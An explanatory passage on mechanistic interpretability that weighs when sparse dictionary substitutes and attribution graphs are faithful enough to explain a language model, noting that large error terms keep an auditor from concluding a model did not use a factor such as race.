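A closer match to the original weights does not guarantee better predictions. Fitting the factors without sample text brought their product closer to the original matrix than fitting them with it, but the model predicted text less well. When the factors had a quarter as many non-zero entries as the matrix, the relative error was 0.366 without sample text and 0.415 with it.

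### When is an imperfect substitute good enough?

The best argument for accepting a substitute is that explanations in terms of the original units are much longer. Shi and colleagues cite a study of subject-verb agreement in a small language model, where about 100 dictionary directions accounted for most of the behaviour, but it took about 1,500 hidden units to account for half of it. Another advantage is that error terms show how much is missing, which most explanations do not.

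However, the circuits actually interpreted in that study were smaller and had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, and removing the error terms severely disrupted the model. The errors are also larger on some passages than on others. These passages are mostly the same for small and large dictionaries, so they may stay unexplained as dictionaries grow.

Rudin's objection to using one model to explain another on every input applies here, because the substitute is sometimes wrong. Its errors seem acceptable when researchers use the substitute only to decide what to test. If a graph indicates that "Digital" contributed the D in "DAG", a researcher can change that word, or ablate the relevant direction in the original model, and see whether the D disappears.

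Using a substitute to show that a model did *not* use something is much harder than showing that it did. With a replacement score of 0.61, 39% of the influence on the output passes through error terms, whose contents are unknown. An auditor who finds no node for race in the graph of a loan decision therefore can't conclude that the model didn't use race.
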